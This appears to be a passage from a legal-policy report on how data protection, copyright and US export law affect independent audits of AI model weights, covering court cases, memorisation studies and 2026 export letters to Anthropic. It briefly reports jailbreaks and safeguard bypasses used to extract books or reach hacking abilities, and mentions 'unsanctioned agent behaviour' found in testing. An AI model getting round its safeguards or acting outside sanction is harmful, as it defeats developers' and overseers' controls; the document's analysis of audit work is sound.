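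In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that CK had a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. It had to show her which of her data the agency had used. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. The agency could not claim that its method was too complex to explain, and it had to explain why the good score it had sent her differed from the bad one behind the refusal.

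Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy the duty to explain. The right to an explanation therefore does not entitle people to the weights. The weights are a far longer and less intelligible formula than anything the credit agency used, so a developer that sent them would still have to provide an explanation.

Suppose an employer lets a language model reject job applicants without human review. A rejected applicant could ask which parts of the application affected the decision, and whether the result would have been different without, for example, a two-year gap in employment. The developer or the employer can find out by running the application through the model again with that fact changed. Asking the model for its reasons and passing them on would be unwise, because its account may not match what determined the answer, and the Court wants the principles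 actually applied.

If the company believes that the explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's personal data, the CJEU requires it to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also rejected an Austrian law that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. British courts can likewise inspect disputed information privately before deciding whether the person is entitled to it.

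The duty to hand over disputed secrets covers only information that the person might be owed, so a developer can argue that it does not cover the weights, because no explanation would include them. But the authority can still rely on Article 58 if it needs to check whether the explanation is true. A person who suspects that an explanation is false should therefore ask the authority to test the system and say why they doubt the explanation. CK, for example, could point out that the refusal came despite a good score.

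The right also applies only when a decision rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects. A credit score can count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it, but the right may not apply if a company uses a model only to advise a human decision-maker.

### When an evaluator receives the weights

Under the GDPR, even storing personal data counts as processing. If a model is not anonymous, an evaluator who takes a copy of the weights is processing the data of everyone whose data the weights retain. An evaluator that decides for itself what to test and why is normally a controller, the GDPR's term for an organisation responsible for the processing, and needs a legal basis for it.

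The most likely basis is legitimate interest. The EDPB breaks this down into three steps, and an evaluator testing whether a model helps with cyberattacks might go through them like this:

1. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real. Finding out whether a widely used model helps criminals should qualify.
2. The processing must be necessary, with no less intrusive way of achieving the aim. This is where a request for a copy may fail, because the evaluator can usually run the same tests on the developer's servers.
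3. The interests of the people in the data must not outweigh the evaluator's. Strong security, a promise not to look for personal data, and early deletion would all help.

The second step gives evaluators another reason to ask to run operations on the model instead of asking for a copy of the weights. Working on the developer's servers does not remove the duty, because viewing personal data also counts as processing. But an evaluator who sees only test scores has much less to justify than one who keeps several terabytes of the developer's weights on a university computer.

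An evaluator could also work as the developer's processor, handling the data on the developer's behalf and under its instructions. The developer's legal basis would then cover the work. This is convenient but hard to reconcile with the evaluator's independence, since the developer would formally direct the audit.

The GDPR prohibits processing sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, unless a specific exception applies. The EDPB notes that the Court of Justice has extended this prohibition to entire sets of data collected together, if they contain even one sensitive item and the items could not be separated at collection. Nobody can cleanly remove a single memorised diagnosis from model weights, so if an authority applied this rule to weights, an evaluator would need an exception for the entire file.

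The Omnibus may create an exception for developers that leaves evaluators out. The June draft in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) would let developers leave sensitive data in a model if it is there by accident and removing it would take disproportionate effort. The developer would have to protect that data from disclosure and from being "otherwise made available to third parties". A developer could quote those words to refuse to give an evaluator a copy of the model. The exception covers the development and technical operation of AI, and it is unclear whether an outside audit counts as either.

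An evaluator may also have to check whether the developer trained the model lawfully. The EDPB expects this check from a company that deploys someone else's model, especially if a court or an authority has already found a violation. The opinion discusses deployment, not audits, but an authority could reasonably ask an evaluator whether it made a similar check. The check should be lighter if the evaluator keeps the model offline and does not share its outputs.

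When a developer cites data protection as its reason for refusing access, the evaluator should ask whether the developer considers the model anonymous. A developer that tells regulators its model contains no personal data cannot easily tell an evaluator that privacy law forbids sharing it. It could try to reconcile the two positions by arguing, based on *EDPS v SRB*, that the weights would become personal data in the hands of someone able to extract such data from them. But that would come close to admitting that a thief with the same skills could also extract the data, which would weaken any claim that the model is anonymous under the Board's test.

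### Sending the weights abroad

Personal data may leave the EU only under certain conditions, so sending weights that contain it to an evaluator outside the EU is a regulated transfer. The recipient's location matters, not its nationality. The rules can also bind an American developer if the GDPR applies to what it does with the model.

An evaluator in the UK can receive personal data from the EU without extra transfer safeguards, because the European Commission has decided that British law protects such data adequately. For the US, a similar decision covers only organisations that have joined the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. Only companies under the authority of the Federal Trade Commission or the Department of Transportation can join, which excludes many non-profits, and a good number of AI evaluators are non-profits. An excluded evaluator would normally have to sign the Commission's standard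 contract clauses, and the sender would have to assess whether American law lets the evaluator comply with them. Lawyers at large companies do this work routinely, but it is a burden for a team of five.

European regulators treat remote access as a data transfer if someone in another country can view the data on a screen, so a researcher in California who logs into a server in Dublin may need the same paperwork as one who receives the file. It is better for the researcher to send the test program to Dublin, where the developer's staff run it and return only a table of success rates, which identifies nobody. The researcher then has to trust the staff to run the right program on the right model, and may want a European colleague present.

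### The research provisions

The GDPR relaxes some of its rules for scientific research. A researcher may reuse data that someone else collected for another purpose, which matters here because nobody collected the training data for an audit. The researcher also need not notify each person if that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, as it would for everyone whose data is in a large model. The researcher must then protect those people in other ways, such as by publishing a notice. In return, Article 89 requires safeguards, above all that researchers use no more personal data than they need.

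These provisions let an evaluator lawfully accept what a developer offers, but they do not give anyone a right of access. The evaluator still needs a legal basis for processing the data. Research on sensitive data also needs support in EU or national law, and national laws vary. German law, for example, allows such research without consent if the researcher's interests substantially outweigh those of the people concerned.

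It is also uncertain whether a safety audit counts as scientific research. A university study with a published method almost certainly does. A confidential test that a company commissions before a product launch looks more like consulting, even if the same people run the same code. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) records that the first Council draft of the Omnibus dropped a proposed definition of scientific research. The Council's June draft again includes a definition, which mentions a systematic method, independence, verifiability and a contribution to general knowledge. It accepts research by private organisations and research that also serves commercial interests. The UK's 2025 Act is broader still and covers any research that can reasonably be described as scientific, whether commercial or not.

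An evaluator who wants to rely on these provisions should write a protocol before receiving anything. The protocol should state the question, the operations needed to answer it, how long the evaluator will keep the data and what the evaluator will publish. A contract that lets the developer suppress the results would weaken the evaluator's case for relying on the provisions, because research under the June draft should be independent and free from undue pressure.

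## Copyright: weights as a protected work and as a copy of others' works

Copyright can hinder an audit or help one. A developer's copyright claim over the weights is weak in the US and not much stronger in the EU, so copyright alone rarely justifies refusing an audit. An author's claim that the weights contain a copy of a work has succeeded twice in Munich, though neither judgment is final. Such a claim can expose parts of a developer's system that independent evaluators seldom see.

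### Whether a developer owns copyright in its weights

American copyright protects only works with a human author, as the federal appeals court in Washington confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a case about a picture whose owner had named a machine as its only author. A developer's staff choose the training data, the design and the settings, but a program then sets every weight. The developer's position therefore differs from that of a photographer, who owns a picture that a camera recorded, because the photographer's choices of framing and light show in the picture, while nobody at the developer picked any of the weights.

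This doubt also affects open models, because the usual open-source licences are copyright licences. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* examined the 500 most-downloaded models on the hosting platform Hugging Face in January 2026. About 61% had permissive licences such as Apache 2.0, which let an evaluator copy and alter the model freely. Another 18% had custom licences with rules on acceptable use.

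Suppose one of those licences forbids removing the model's safeguards, and an evaluator removes them to test how the model behaves without them. If copyright protects the weights, the developer can sue for infringement. If it doesn't, the developer has to prove that the evaluator agreed to a contract, and American courts are sceptical of terms that a website merely links to.

For closed models, copyright adds little to the protection that secrecy and contracts provide. An evaluator who copies the weights should still get permission for the code that runs the model, because copyright may protect that code even if it doesn't protect the weights.

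In the EU, the Software Directive protects a computer program in any form if it is its author's own intellectual creation. A developer could argue that weights are a program because they instruct a machine, but would still have to show that they contain a human author's intellectual creation.

The EU's separate database right protects substantial spending on obtaining, checking or presenting the contents of a collection, even if no creativity was involved. Training costs enough to qualify, but the items in a database must be independent and individually accessible, and a single weight means nothing without the rest. The EU's Court of Justice also ruled in 2004, in a dispute over horse-racing data, that money spent on creating data does not count. Only makers based in the EU have the right, so Mistral could try this argument but an American company could not.

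British law may be more favorable to developers because it gives copyright in some computer-generated works to whoever made the arrangements for creating them, even without a human author. It is unclear whether this rule covers weights, and the government has consulted on abolishing it.

### The EU right to observe and test software

Under Article 5(3) of the Software Directive, anyone entitled to use a copy of a program may observe, study and test how it works to determine the ideas and principles behind it, while loading or running it as they are permitted to. A contract term that removes this right is void. The UK has kept this rule.

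An evaluator can rely on this right without settling whether weights are a program. If they are, the right covers them, and if they are not, testing them cannot infringe copyright in a program.

A 2024 ruling by the Court of Justice, *Sony v Datel*, may protect some deeper tests. Datel sold software that let players cheat on Sony's PlayStation Portable by changing values that a game had placed in the console's memory. The Court held that this did not infringe copyright in the game, because Datel's software did not change the game's code. Altering a model's activations looks similar, since they exist only while the model runs. Fine-tuning changes the stored weights, so it would probably need permission if a court treated the weights as a protected program.

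The right does not oblige a developer to supply a copy. Someone who subscribes to a chatbot sends requests to the developer's computers, so they probably have no copy to test. The right is more useful to a hospital that runs a vendor's model on its own servers under a contract that forbids testing.

### Section 1201 and the refused exemption

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) makes it illegal to bypass a technical lock, such as encryption, that controls access to a copyrighted work, even if the person does nothing else wrong. A court can award between $200 and $2,500 for each act, and wilful violations for profit can lead to prison.

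Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office. In the 2024 round, researchers asked for an exemption to study bias and other untrustworthy behaviour in generative AI. They feared legal action for getting around a model's safeguards to test it.

The Register advised against the exemption, and the Librarian refused it in October 2024. The researchers had complained of suspended accounts and restrictive terms of use. The Register thought these problems came from companies' control over their online platforms, not from section 1201, so an exemption would not solve them. The Register accepted that the research was important but suggested that Congress or other agencies might be better placed to act.

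That reasoning offers some reassurance to an evaluator who only sends prompts, because the Register did not see section 1201 as the main obstacle to such work. The evaluator could still be sued, however. An existing exemption for good-faith security research covers finding and fixing security flaws, but testing a model for political bias is hard to describe that way. Neither exemption would have excused someone who broke into a developer's servers.

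It is also unclear whether section 1201 covers a lock on a file of weights, because it applies only to locks that protect copyrighted works. If the weights are not copyrighted, the developer could argue that the lock protects the code stored with them or the books they have memorised. The second argument would support the book authors' claim that the weights contain copies of their work.

The 2024 exemptions expire in October 2027, and the Librarian has to decide on new ones by then. In the last round, the deadline for new proposals came about 14 months before the decision. If the Copyright Office has kept to that calendar, this round's deadline passed in the summer of 2026, and evaluators can now only comment on others' proposals.

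### Nine song lyrics in Munich

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and composers, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine songs. It won most of its case before LG München I, a regional court in Munich, in *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), usually called *GEMA v OpenAI*. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained its models on the lyrics. GEMA's lawyers asked GPT-4 and GPT-4o questions such as "What are the lyrics of [song title]?" with web search turned off, and got recognisable versions back.

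OpenAI replied that its models store patterns of language, not texts, and that GEMA had provoked the answers. It submitted a riddle with 13 questions, whose answers formed lines from two of the songs, to show that a user can make a model produce almost anything. The court thought the riddle only showed, by contrast, how simple GEMA's questions had been. It also ruled out coincidence, because the lyrics were too long and complex to have been produced by chance.

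Under German law, a copy must fix the work physically and let people perceive it, if necessary with a device. The court found the lyrics fixed in the model's parameters, even though nobody could point to a separate block of data that held them. It compared the parameters to an MP3 file, which discards part of the recording but still counts as a copy. People could perceive the lyrics by asking the chatbot for them.

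The court added that a model can contain a copy even if people need special knowledge, such as full access to the parameters, to perceive it. On this view, a developer that filters lyrics out of a chatbot's answers still has a copy of them in the model's weights.

OpenAI also relied on an EU exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to find patterns. The court accepted that the exception can cover copies made to prepare training data, but held that it did not cover memorised lyrics, because they remain in the finished model and serve no further analysis. The court ordered OpenAI to stop, to account for its use of the lyrics and the revenue from it, and to pay damages. Each breach of the order could cost OpenAI up to €250,000.

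German scholars disagree about the judgment. Förster (2026) cites Hofmann, who finds it convincing at its core, and Peukert, who criticizes it. Peukert objects that parameters do not represent any particular work and that an output is not determined until the model generates it. Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, similarly argues that the court interpreted reproduction too broadly. Peukert's second objection seems weak for a text that a model repeats almost every time, but stronger for one that appears once in a thousand attempts.

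### Suno and the 338 prompts

The same court went further in *GEMA v Suno*, a case about a program that generates songs. LG München I (2026) decided on 31 July that Suno's models contained copies of five songs and the refrain of a sixth. GEMA's staff and lawyers had prompted the program with each song's original lyrics, title and style, but nothing about the melody. The resulting tunes were not identical to the originals, so the judges compared them, in places note by note, and found them recognisable.

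GEMA entered 338 prompts, including 176 for "Atemlos durch die Nacht" and four for "Mambo No. 5". It said it had chosen the most striking example of infringement for each song. That is a reasonable way to prove that a copy exists, but a safety auditor who reported only the most striking result from 176 attempts would mislead readers about how often the problem occurs.

Suno argued that a copy must be a stable stored state that people can retrieve repeatedly, whatever the context. LG München I answered that the model had such a state, and that someone with full access to the parameters could retrieve it that way. This is technically doubtful, because even researchers who have the weights generally have to run the model on some input before a work comes out, and the choice of input matters.

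The court banned Suno from storing the music as parameters in Germany, where a contractor's servers held copies of the model. It also held that offering the model to users communicates the memorised works to the public. SKW Schwarz's *GEMA v. Suno* (2026) reports that the court applied American law to the training and found that the training was not fair use, the US exception for some unlicensed copying. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* notes that only collecting societies can bring such a claim over foreign training before a German court.

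Both judgments come from a court of first instance. OpenAI's appeal is before Munich's higher regional court, and the law firm Reed Smith says the Suno judgment is not final either. The firm also expected the EU's Court of Justice to rule in September 2026 in *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian publisher's case about a chatbot. That ruling could affect how far anyone can rely on the Munich judgments, because German courts have to follow the EU court's reading of EU copyright law.

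### Getty Images v Stability AI

A week before the first Munich judgment, the High Court in London reached the opposite result for Stable Diffusion, an image generator from Stability AI. The photo agency Getty Images had dropped its claim about training because it could not show that any training took place in the UK. It still argued that Stability had imported an "infringing copy" by making the model available there.

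The judge accepted that something intangible, such as a file of weights, can be an infringing copy. But she found that this model was not an infringing copy because it had never stored or reproduced any of Getty's photographs. Getty received permission to appeal on this point in December 2025.

| | *GEMA v OpenAI* | *Getty v Stability AI* | *GEMA v Suno* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 11 November 2025 | 4 November 2025 | 31 July 2026 |
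| Works | Nine song lyrics | Photographs | Five songs and a refrain |
| Finding about the model | Plain questions brought out the lyrics | It stored none of the photographs | Lyrics, title and style brought out the tunes |
| Is the model a copy? | Yes | No | Yes |

The Munich and London courts may disagree less than their decisions suggest. The models in the Munich case could reproduce the works at issue, while the London judge found that the model had not stored any. A novelist who can extract a chapter from a model could therefore argue in London that *Getty* does not apply. In both countries, a claimant would need good evidence of memorisation.

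### How easy extraction has to be

More than a hundred American lawsuits accuse AI companies of copyright infringement, but by mid-2026 no American court had decided whether a model is a copy of the works it has memorised. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* predicts that courts will look at how a model behaves and treat it as a copy only if the work is straightforward to extract. Mark Lemley, one of its two authors, used to represent AI companies in several of these cases, though the paper calls its prediction unsatisfying as policy.

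In *No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training*, Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026) argue for a wider test. The US statute counts something as a copy if people can perceive the work from it "with the aid of a machine", and they take this to include forensic analysis and deliberate attacks on the model. They cite *Micro Star v. FormGen* (1998), in which the court found that files telling a computer game where to place its existing artwork were infringing, even though they contained none of the artwork. The precedent gives their argument limited support, because the court treated the files as unauthorised sequels, which are derivative works, and American judges have rejected the claim that training alone makes a model a derivative work.

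The choice of test affects what an author can ask to inspect. If extraction must be straightforward, the main evidence is how the model answers ordinary users, and a developer can reasonably argue that nobody needs to inspect the weights. If extraction by any technical means is enough, tests with the filters off become relevant, and weight-level access may too. The Munich court has taken the broader view, though the chatbot's answers were enough for GEMA to win.

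### Measuring how much of a book a model retains

The best measurements of memorization come from a 2025 study by A. Feder Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models*. They tested more than a dozen models on dozens of books. They gave each model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. They repeated this for passages starting every ten characters through each book.

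Meta's Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 42% of the first Harry Potter book in this way, counting only 50-token passages with a probability above one half. To reach that threshold, a model has to give the correct tokens an average probability of about 98.6% each, which could not happen by coincidence. An earlier Llama model of similar size could reproduce about 4% of the book. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who was suing Meta, the figure for Llama 3.1 70B was 0.13%. Memorisation of one famous book is therefore weak evidence that a model has memorised a less famous one.

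The researchers needed the token probabilities because sampling outputs would have been impractical at this scale. A novel of 440,000 characters contains about 44,000 passages, so sampling 1,000 outputs for each would have meant 44 million outputs for one book.

An access seeker has to specify the function precisely. An author needs the probability of a continuation that the author supplies, but some interfaces report probabilities only for the tokens the model generated, and perhaps a few alternatives.

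Queries alone can sometimes prove memorisation in a closed product. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to extract the first Harry Potter book from four commercial systems and reported the results in January 2026 in *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*. They recovered about 77% of the book from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70% from xAI's Grok 3 without having to bypass any safeguards, and nearly 96% from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards.

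OpenAI's GPT-4.1 yielded only 4% of the book before it refused to continue, so the test doesn't show whether the model had memorised little of the book or had memorised more than it would output. An author could probably tell which if the developer measured the token probabilities with the refusals bypassed. This is a good argument against a developer that insists on black-box tests.

### When an evaluator holds a memorised copy

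If the Munich court is right, an evaluator in Germany who downloads a model that has memorised protected lyrics makes another copy of them. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* concludes that the same would be true in the US if a court accepted that a model contains a copy. Downloading open weights to a company's server would then copy the works they contain, even if nobody ever extracted those works.

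An American evaluator could claim fair use, and a European one could invoke the exception for text and data mining. The European evaluator may have a better case than OpenAI had, because the Munich court rejected OpenAI's defence on the ground that the lyrics in the finished model served no further analysis, whereas an evaluator copies the weights to analyse them. Research organisations such as universities have a stronger version of the exception, which contracts cannot override. But the exception requires lawful access to the works, and it is uncertain whether an unlicensed copy inside a model can provide that.

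Running the tests on the developer's servers avoids most of this problem, as it does for memorised personal data.

### How rightsholders can obtain evidence

Through discovery in an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant material from the other and ask to inspect, test or sample files, if the burden is proportionate. An author who claims that a model contains a copy of their book has an unusually direct argument for inspecting the weights, because the weights are the alleged copy. Trade secrecy rarely defeats such a request outright, because the judge can issue a protective order. American courts can also order a company in their district to provide evidence for a case abroad, which may help a European claimant.

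European courts have no discovery on that scale, but a 2004 directive on enforcing intellectual property rights offers two narrower tools. A claimant who has produced reasonably available evidence can ask the court to order the other side to hand over specified items. Before suing, a claimant can also ask for an order to preserve evidence. The order may allow the disputed goods to be described in detail, sampled or seized, and in urgent cases the court can issue it without warning the defendant.

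In France, a bailiff carries out such an order. German courts usually send an independent expert and decide on the defendant's secrecy objections before the claimant sees the report. The claimant then has to sue within about a month or the order lapses. If the claim fails, the claimant may have to compensate the defendant.

A songwriter who has a few suspicious outputs from a model could ask a German court to have an expert run the model with its filters off, on the German servers that hold it, and record the probabilities it assigns to the disputed songs. This request is modest and fits the purpose of the directive, while a request to seize the weights would be much harder to justify. No such order against an AI developer appears to be public, so the first request would probably be argued at length.

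### What courts have let claimants inspect

American claimants have mostly inspected data. In the authors' case against OpenAI, the parties agreed that experts could examine training data in a secure room, on an offline computer. The New York Times and other newspapers searched OpenAI's training data on virtual machines that OpenAI provided. In November 2024 the newspapers said that OpenAI's engineers had accidentally erased a week's worth of their work. That risk is a good reason for any evaluator working on a developer's servers to keep separate records. In January 2026 a judge upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed.

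No public court order appears to have given a copyright claimant the weights of a closed model. Access to weights was hardly an issue in the authors' case against Meta, because anyone could obtain the Llama models. GEMA did not need the weights because it could prove memorisation from outputs. Many American claimants care more about what a company copied for training, and the training data is better evidence of that.

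The usual procedure is also hard to apply to large models in practice, because courts designed it for source code, which an expert can read on one locked-down computer. A large model needs a rack of specialised processors to run, so a claimant should ask for specific tests on the defendant's own machines and make sure that the order explicitly mentions token probabilities.

### Why the findings seldom help a safety audit

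A protective order normally lets the claimant's lawyers and approved experts use confidential material only for that lawsuit. Suppose an author's expert, while testing for memorised passages with the filters off, notices that the model gives detailed help with growing a dangerous pathogen. The expert cannot publish this or send it to the AI Office without the court's permission, because breaking the order could be contempt of court. The author's lawyers could ask the judge for permission, but the discovery would not help their client's claim, and the developer would object.

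The questions in a copyright case are also too narrow. A court allows tests that bear on copying, so an expert would struggle to justify fine-tuning a model to see whether it can plan a cyberattack. If the parties settle, the experts usually have to return or destroy what they received, and the public may never learn what they found. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action by authors.

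Judgments do make some facts public. Before that settlement, the judge disclosed in a ruling that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books. The Munich court issued two secrecy orders during the OpenAI case, which GEMA asked it to lift, but it published its reasoning in detail.

Claimants who want their experts' work to be more widely useful should raise this before they sign a protective order. They can propose a clause that lets an expert report a serious danger in confidence to a named regulator, after giving the developer a few days to object to the judge. A developer might accept such a clause at the start of a case, before anyone has found anything.

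## Export control: how an auditor's nationality and location matter

US export law can treat an American and a French evaluator differently even when they run the same test on the same model. No US rule currently lists model weights, so a foreign evaluator usually needs no export licence to examine them. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department sent a letter that cut off every foreign user of two Anthropic models, and it could send another at any time.

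### Which items the rules cover

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover most goods, software and technology other than dedicated weapons. The regulations apply to nearly everything in the United States and still apply to American items abroad. If a Californian company stores weights in Dublin, sending them to Paris is a "reexport" and may need American permission.

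Most items that fall under the regulations need no licence. BIS keeps a list of the sensitive ones, gives each type a code called an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), and sets out which destinations require a licence. An unlisted item can be exported without a licence unless it is going to an embargoed country or a blacklisted organisation, or is meant for one of a few forbidden uses, such as weapons of mass destruction or foreign military intelligence. Closed weights are currently unlisted, but BIS can still require a licence for a particular item or recipient by sending a company an "is-informed" letter. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation.

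US export regulations do not cover published information. A team in Brazil can therefore study Meta's open Llama models without a licence, and an evaluator does not need one to make its findings public.

### When an inspection counts as an export

Sending an item out of the United States is an export. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country also counts as one, called a deemed export, and letting that person look at something that reveals the technology can be enough. US citizens, permanent residents and people with refugee status or asylum do not count as foreign persons. For everyone else, BIS goes by the most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so it would treat a researcher who was born in Iran and later became a British citizen as British.

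The rule on deemed exports covers technology and source code but not object code, so whether it applies to an audit depends on how the weights are classified. Suppose a French researcher examines weights in a developer's San Francisco office. The developer has made an export to France if the weights are controlled technology, but not if they are object code and no copy leaves the country.

Weights do not fit the EAR's definition of software or of technology well. The EAR define software as a collection of programs, and nobody wrote the weights as a program. They define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some item, and it is unclear what that item is in the case of weights. The technology definition lists "models" as an example, but Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the word has been there since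 at least 1996, so it does not refer to language models. BIS classified weights as technology when it first listed them, and that is the safer assumption for anyone planning an audit.

If a model's weights did need a licence, common audit arrangements would probably fall under the rules like this:

| What a foreign auditor does | Is it an export? |
|---|---|
| Sends queries from abroad | Not according to BIS's published opinions, but the June 2026 letter treated it as one |
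| Sends a test program that the developer runs, and receives only scores | Probably not |
| Reads activations or gradients from abroad | Unclear, since enough of them may reveal the weights |
| Inspects the weights on the developer's machine in the US | Yes, a deemed export |
| Receives a copy abroad | Yes |

Storing a properly encrypted file abroad usually doesn't count as an export, but giving a foreign person the key can.

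### The control on weights that BIS never enforced

The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025 in the last days of the Biden administration, mainly concerned chips, but it also created ECCN 4E091, the first export control on model weights. The entry covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Ten thousand chips that each perform a thousand trillion operations per second would take about four months to perform that many.

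The entry applied only to closed weights, and BIS left out closed models less powerful than the best open one because controlling those would have achieved little. Companies based in 18 allied countries, including Britain, France and Germany, could have received controlled weights without a licence if they met certain conditions. Poland was not among the 18, so a laboratory in Warsaw would have needed a licence that BIS expected to refuse. The rule appears to have exempted deemed exports, which would have let a Polish researcher examine the same weights in San Francisco.

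The rule also affected cloud companies. A Chinese firm that trained a large model on rented American computers would want the weights at the end. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* explains that the rule therefore presumed some of these rentals would lead to an unauthorised export of weights.

None of this constrained an audit, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told its officials not to enforce the Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to comply, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repealed the rule in November 2026, removing its worldwide licence requirement. (For anyone searching the text, it calls AI "Super Intelligence", as a recent executive order requires.) Besides ECCN 4E091, BIS deleted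 several licence exceptions, according to Morrison Foerster. It kept one exception for chip manufacturers and the worldwide reach of its rule on foreign-made chips, neither of which concerns weights.

A developer that still cites 4E091 to refuse an audit is relying on an entry that no longer exists. However, the government still has the power to send letters.

### The letters to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, requiring a licence for foreign access to Claude Fable 5, which the public could use, and Claude Mythos 5, a less restricted version for selected organisations. According to Mayer Brown, the requirement covered even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (Willison, 2026) quotes a statement in which Anthropic complained that the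 letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

Unable to screen out foreign users, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone within hours. Its other models stayed available.

The dispute began with a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that an Amazon researcher found one in Fable 5 and that Amazon's chief executive told the government. Officials feared the jailbreak gave users access to the model's full hacking abilities, such as finding unknown flaws in software and writing programs to exploit them.

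On 26 June Lutnick partly lifted the requirement for Mythos 5 in a second letter, which let certain "trusted partners", named in an annex, use the model without a licence. The exemption also covered foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. A French engineer employed by one of those organisations could therefore use Mythos 5 without a licence, but an evaluator at a British government institute could not. The second letter did not mention Fable 5.

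The department withdrew the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* links the withdrawal to tighter safeguards and an offer of expanded early access for the US government. Fable 5 returned the next day. SC Magazine UK says Anthropic first introduced a system for verifying nationality, although the withdrawal should have removed any legal need for one. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations.

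### What happened to foreign evaluators

The UK AI Security Institute lost access to the models while it was evaluating them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The British government asked Washington for an exemption. Ingham (2026) reported in *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* that the lobbying had produced little by mid-June because American officials still worried about letting the technology go abroad. The institute evidently regained access after the controls ended, since it later published findings about "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5.

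The British institute lost access again in September, this time without a licence requirement. On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved American organisations only and, for the first time, left the institute out of pre-release testing. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a week earlier, so this was not yet a general ban. Later that month, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked both companies to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes an unnamed official's explanation: "Because they're American companies". The official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners.

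In October the White House reversed its position. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, citing The Telegraph, reports that the institute regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) describes the new position as permission to share, and the developers still decide whether they will.

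A request like this can be harder for an evaluator to deal with than a letter. A licence requirement has a stated scope, and the developer can apply for a licence and perhaps go to court if it is refused, but a developer that complies with a phone call has no decision to appeal. Such requests were common in 2026. In June the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to partners it had approved, which Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called the first request of its kind before a release. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, citing CNBC, reports that the government later had to approve the lists of organisations given early access to the companies' models for security work. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

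An evaluator who suddenly loses access should ask the developer whether it has received a licence requirement or a request. The developer may answer. Anthropic, for example, announced its June letter the day it arrived.

### Whether remote access is an export

The June letter treated use of a model over the internet as an export. BIS had taken a different view for years. The law firm Wiley Rein summarises BIS's earlier advisory opinions in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Under those opinions, a company that hosts a program in the United States does not export it by letting foreigners use it remotely, provided the users cannot download the program and receive no code, licence key or controlled technology. A person chatting with Fable 5 meets those conditions, but an evaluator who reads activations may not, so the opinions protect black-box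 testing much better than weight-level work.

Three of these opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, were still on the BIS website when the letter arrived. An advisory opinion doesn't bind the department forever, but a court would want the department to explain why it had abandoned a reading that a whole industry relied on.

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would let BIS control remote access to listed items. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the House considered the bill necessary because export controls had not traditionally covered foreign use of American online software. That is only weak support for the objection to the letter, because legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt. The bill is still pending. If it becomes law, a British evaluator who only sends queries could need a licence for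 any listed model.

The November rule keeps a narrower version of the old position. It requires a licence for advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go into a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. The limit is equivalent to roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips. A Chinese evaluator could test most open models on far fewer chips, so it would not reach the limit by itself. But BIS counts all the computing power a data centre provides to such companies, so a cautious operator may turn away even small customers.

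### The other legal objections

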